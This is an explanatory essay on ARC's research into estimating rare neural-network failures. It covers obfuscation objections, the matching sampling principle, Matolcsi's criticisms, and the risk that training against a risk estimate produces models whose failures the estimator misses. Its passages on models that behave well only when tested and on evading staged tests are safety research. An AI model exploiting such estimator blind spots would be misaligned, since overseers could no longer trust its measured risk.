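Christiano and colleagues give a precise example that uses indistinguishability obfuscation, the method of scrambling programs that also defeated the first definition of universal computational extractors. They start with a circuit that outputs 1 on every $m$-bit input. They then take a function $g$ that maps exactly one string of $m+1$ bits to all zeros, and they assume nobody can feasibly tell whether that string begins with 0 or 1. Finally, they change the circuit so that it outputs 0 on an input $z$ if $g$ maps 0 followed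 by $z$ to all zeros.

If the special string begins with 1, the change has no effect and the two circuits compute the same function, so nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. If the string begins with 0, the changed circuit outputs 0 on exactly one input. Since nobody can tell which case holds, nobody can distinguish the scrambled original from a scrambled circuit that outputs 0 on one input. An efficient method of finding proofs that the scrambled original always outputs 1 would distinguish them, because no such proof exists for the other circuit. So no such method exists if the obfuscation is secure.

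The reply is that the conjecture only requires the advice to exist, even if nobody can find it. Whoever scrambled the circuit could have kept the original and a record of the random choices used. With these, a verifier can repeat the scrambling and check that it produces the same circuit. If the scrambling method provably preserves a circuit's behaviour, the record explains why the scrambled circuit always outputs 1. The secret key in the objection can thus serve as the advice. Hilton stresses that the verifier only has to use the advice to distinguish circuits that might have the property from random ones, and doesn't have to treat it as a proof.

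This answers the objection to the conjecture as ARC states it. The conjecture could still be false if some circuit has the property for a reason that no short advice captures, even with every secret revealed. A comment under ARC's post acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC says its belief in the conjecture is part of why it believes in its overall research agenda, and it would consider changing direction if somebody refuted the conjecture.

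The objection still matters to anyone who wants to use an estimator, because somebody has to supply the advice. A developer can try to record it while training a network, but a designer who has deliberately hidden something has a strong reason to withhold it.

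## Does training make a network less like a hash function?

Someone who hides a trigger in a circuit chooses the circuit for that purpose. Ordinary training has no hidden purpose, but it also selects, from all the weights a network could have, some that perform well. Cryptographers select hash functions in nearly the opposite way, by discarding candidates in which they find a useful pattern.

### Selecting for and against structure

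NIST chose a function called Keccak as the SHA-3 hash function in a public competition that ran from November 2007 to October 2012. It announced the competition after the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, and received 64 submissions. It admitted 51 to the first round, kept 14 for the second in July 2009, and named five finalists in December 2010.

During NIST's SHA-3 competition, cryptanalysts, including rival designers, looked for ways to tell each candidate from a random function. They also attacked weakened versions to see how much safety margin a design had. In 2012, for example, Dinur, Dunkelman and Shamir published collisions for Keccak reduced from 24 rounds of mixing to 4. NIST also considered speed and hardware costs. No amount of searching proves that Keccak has no exploitable structure, but many skilled people had a reason to find some and failed.

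Training a network only makes sense if the result has structure. Suppose a network gets 900 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. A function that answers at random does at least this well with probability below $10^{-161}$. Cryptographers would consider a hash function broken if anyone could predict a bit of its output with 90% accuracy without running it.

People have spent years trying to refute the presumption of independence for hash functions, whereas we already know that it leaves out some large relations in a trained network. It may still hold for part of the network. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured component, which training selected for low error, plus a random component. An estimator could then apply the presumption to the random component once it has a description of the structured one.

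### The matching sampling principle

ARC now calls deductive estimates "mechanistic", and its matching sampling principle precisely defines its target for them. ARC illustrates the intuition with a circuit that reads 100 random bits. Treating the gates as independent gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, and 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. What could a deductive estimator do here?

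How an explanation helps the estimator depends on why the circuit's output is biased. If several gates reuse the same inputs, an explanation can describe the resulting correlations, and the estimator can use them to correct its answer without running the circuit. But if only the first 10 bits affect the output, the circuit may return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations for no reason. The explanation can then show that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator only has to run the circuit on those 1,024 combinations. If it has time to run only 512, it uses one half as the average for the rest. When the outputs are like coin tosses, its expected squared error is a quarter of what 512 random samples would give.

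In general, let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$. It receives a random input $x$ and a second random input $c$, which determines the average to be estimated. The principle states that each architecture has a deductive estimator $G$, and each $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ at most proportional in length to $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

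The right-hand side is the expected squared error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and $G$ is allowed about as much time as it takes to run the network that many times. The statement isn't fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that an estimator must never extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't.

For rare failures, merely matching sampling would be useless. Suppose a network fails with probability $10^{-18}$ and the estimator gets the time of a million runs. The variance is also about $10^{-18}$, so the inequality allows a typical error of

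$$\sqrt{10^{-6}\cdot10^{-18}}=10^{-12},$$

which is a million times the probability itself. Even an answer of 0 would satisfy it. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones. The principle doesn't promise this.

### What a record of training adds

The principle is only that an explanation exists, so ARC has a second version, "train and explain", in which a second program follows the training program and builds the explanation as it goes. The explaining program is given the same random choices and may take at most a constant factor longer than training. If it takes equally long, the developer's costs double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

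The training record shows structure as training adds it, when it may be much easier to recognise than in the finished weights. If someone has obfuscated a network, its finished weights may reveal nothing useful, and one researcher at ARC gives this as a main reason for watching the training process.

The record also shows how extensively training searched the possible weights. ARC considers an architecture in which each setting of the weights gives a completely different random function, as if every setting had its own random oracle. Suppose each function returns 0 or 1 on each of 10,000 inputs. Each function's average output is close to 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If a training program tries a million settings and keeps the one whose average is furthest from 50%, that average will typically be off by about 2.5 points.

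Nothing in the finished weights explains this deviation. A program that monitored the search can report it, but the estimator has to use the report without being able to verify it. ARC accepts this. It thinks that requiring verifiable advice would mean increasing the allowed computing time by a factor of the length of $\theta$, which it doesn't expect to be feasible.

Cryptographers also care about how a designer chose numbers that look random. SHA-256's constants come from the cube roots of primes, and such a simple rule leaves a designer little room to search for a weak set.

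Wu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a deductive estimator can match or beat *any* estimation procedure, not just sampling, if it is given the training trajectory or selection process of the parameters involved. Their intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. The conjecture, which they call bold, implies for example that someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strengths and weaknesses, without having them play.

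Nobody knows what form the advice should take. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fully describe it. That description is short, but recovering the network from it means repeating the training. The ARC researcher suggests that an estimator might need a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to use. ARC has also noticed a problem with relying on compressed weights. If a network first applies a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to invert) to its weights, the estimator may need a compressed description of the result instead.

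### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on these questions at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the programme. He mainly doubts that anyone can find suitable explanations for networks trained on real data.

Given the word "Barack", GPT-2, an early language model, continues with "Obama". The reason lies outside the network, in American history, so an explanation of the network has to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But if an explanation may contain brute facts, one of them could be "the model behaves well whenever we test it", which would make the explanation useless for detecting a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow. A hash function doesn't raise this problem, since its specification determines everything about its behaviour.

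He also worried that a search for explanations could waste compute. A model might use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without containing any theory that connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations could end up rediscovering gravity before it reached the parts of the model that might be involved in deception. Other behaviour depends on things outside the weights, such as web pages or a program that runs the model's code.

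Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with $+1$ and $-1$, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC couldn't find a simple heuristic argument for it.

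One ARC researcher conceded in reply that no realistic application can avoid the question of brute facts, but preferred to work first on networks whose inputs have an exact mathematical description. In 2026 Paul Christiano, who had returned to ARC as executive director, went further, saying that ARC now aims to explain every learned regularity in a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. ARC had once considered treating "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, but now expects to derive the effect of losing a queen from the rules of chess and the players' networks.

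Christiano relies on the learning method preferring simple facts about data. The link between two names is simple because it takes up very few of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method wouldn't adopt it. He also thinks ARC no longer needs to limit the search. A single explanation, roughly as large as the network, should cover the structure the network has learned, and the estimator can work out unstructured details by using more computing time.

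These replies make the plan more specific and easier to refute, but ARC has yet to build the methods they describe. Christiano says they shift the difficulty to the earlier step of explaining purely computational networks. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that ARC can't yet do this even for the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

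In his post, he says it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He is less confident that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand, so he hopes that phenomena found using gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training) can also be explained using gradient descent. He gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, while Matolcsi put it at roughly zero.

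### Training a model against the estimate

ARC wants to use its estimates during training as well as to inspect finished models. In the plan the ARC researcher describes, developers would estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure throughout training and adjust the weights to lower that probability. Ordinary training may never encounter a very rare failure, in which case it does nothing to discourage it. An estimate based on the weights could discourage failures that have never occurred.

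Training may lower the estimated risk without lowering the actual risk. Suppose a thousand models all fail with probability $10^{-6}$, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest estimate will then be around $10^{-9}$, so a developer who picks that model will have an estimate about a thousand times too low. Gradient descent can find such underestimates more effectively than picking from a thousand models, because it can follow the slope of the estimate directly.

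Training can also favour the kinds of relation that an estimator ignores. For example, an estimator that tracks only pairs misses the earlier relation $Z=XY$ between coin tosses, so it gives the product $XYZ$ an even chance of being 1, although the product always equals 1. Suppose a model contains twenty independent triples of this kind and fails when all twenty products are 1. The estimated probability of failure is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, but the model fails every time. If such failures help the model with its task, training rewards them, and a penalty based on this estimate does little to discourage them.

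In the attack on GKR, the cheater chose the circuit after learning the hash function. Training against an estimate similarly chooses the weights after the developer has fixed the estimator, and it uses the estimator's output at every step. Unlike the malicious circuit, which computed its own challenge, the network doesn't have to compute the estimate itself. Training only has to reach weights for which the estimator makes a favourable error.

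ARC's main protection is that its advice would change with the weights. Whenever the model learns something, the explaining program is supposed to add the same information to the advice, so a plan based on a newly learned fact would show up in the estimate. In GKR, by contrast, the hash function stays the same whatever circuit the cheater designs.

The "train and explain" principle supports this only in part. It implies that every training program has a suitable explaining program, even a training program designed to find weights on which the estimator errs. But if a developer trains against the estimate from an explaining program $E_0$, then $E_0$ becomes part of the training program. The principle implies that some explaining program works for the resulting model, but it could be a different one, $E_1$. If the developer switches to $E_1$, the training program changes again. The developer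 needs an explaining program that stays accurate when used in training, and the principle doesn't imply that one exists.

A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano why a model wouldn't learn to game the explanation instead of the tests. He replied that a bad model can behave exactly like a good one on all training inputs, so a penalty based on how the model works can separate them when a penalty on behaviour can't. He added that ARC would still have to check its methods against a model that is trying to get a low penalty, but he gave no results of such a check.

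There is very little evidence either way. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with a student and a teacher network, lowering the estimate also lowered the real error, but the student was tiny and the task didn't involve rare failures. The White-Box Estimation Challenge used random weights, so it doesn't test the effect of training. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether training against an estimated failure probability produces models for which the estimate is wrong. Wu and colleagues list networks chosen by an adversary among their open problems.

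### What sampling can check

Developers can test an estimate of common behaviour by running the model and counting. If $N$ random runs show no failures, the failure probability is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. For 17 billion runs, the number Wu and colleagues used for their networks, the bound is $1.7\times10^{-10}$. Lowering the bound to $10^{-18}$ would take about 95,000 years at a million runs per second.

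An estimate that failures have probability $10^{-18}$ can be much easier to refute than to confirm. If it were correct, the chance of seeing even one failure in 17 billion runs would be less than one in 50 million, so a single failure would be strong evidence against it.

Sampling can also test parts of an argument. In ARC's example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, 17 billion runs would produce each condition about 17,000 times, which is plenty to check its probability. But if the conditions are independent, any given pair occurs together only once in $10^{12}$ runs on average, so the developers would probably never see it. Its absence would only show that the pair's probability is below about 175 times the predicted value. For all three conditions together, the bound would be 175 million times the predicted value.

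Even these checks are less reliable for capable models. AIcrowd points out that such a model is unlikely to be fooled by staged tests, so running it on many inputs may not reveal whether it would undermine human control in unusual circumstances.

Cryptographers can't test a 256-bit hash function by random trials either. They rely partly on attacks against weakened versions, such as 4-round Keccak, where a successful attack is feasible and easy to verify. Researchers could similarly test an estimator by training a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure that remains common enough to count, perhaps one in a million, and comparing the final estimate with the actual rate. Even if the two agreed, applying the method at $10^{-18}$ would mean extrapolating over twelve orders of magnitude.
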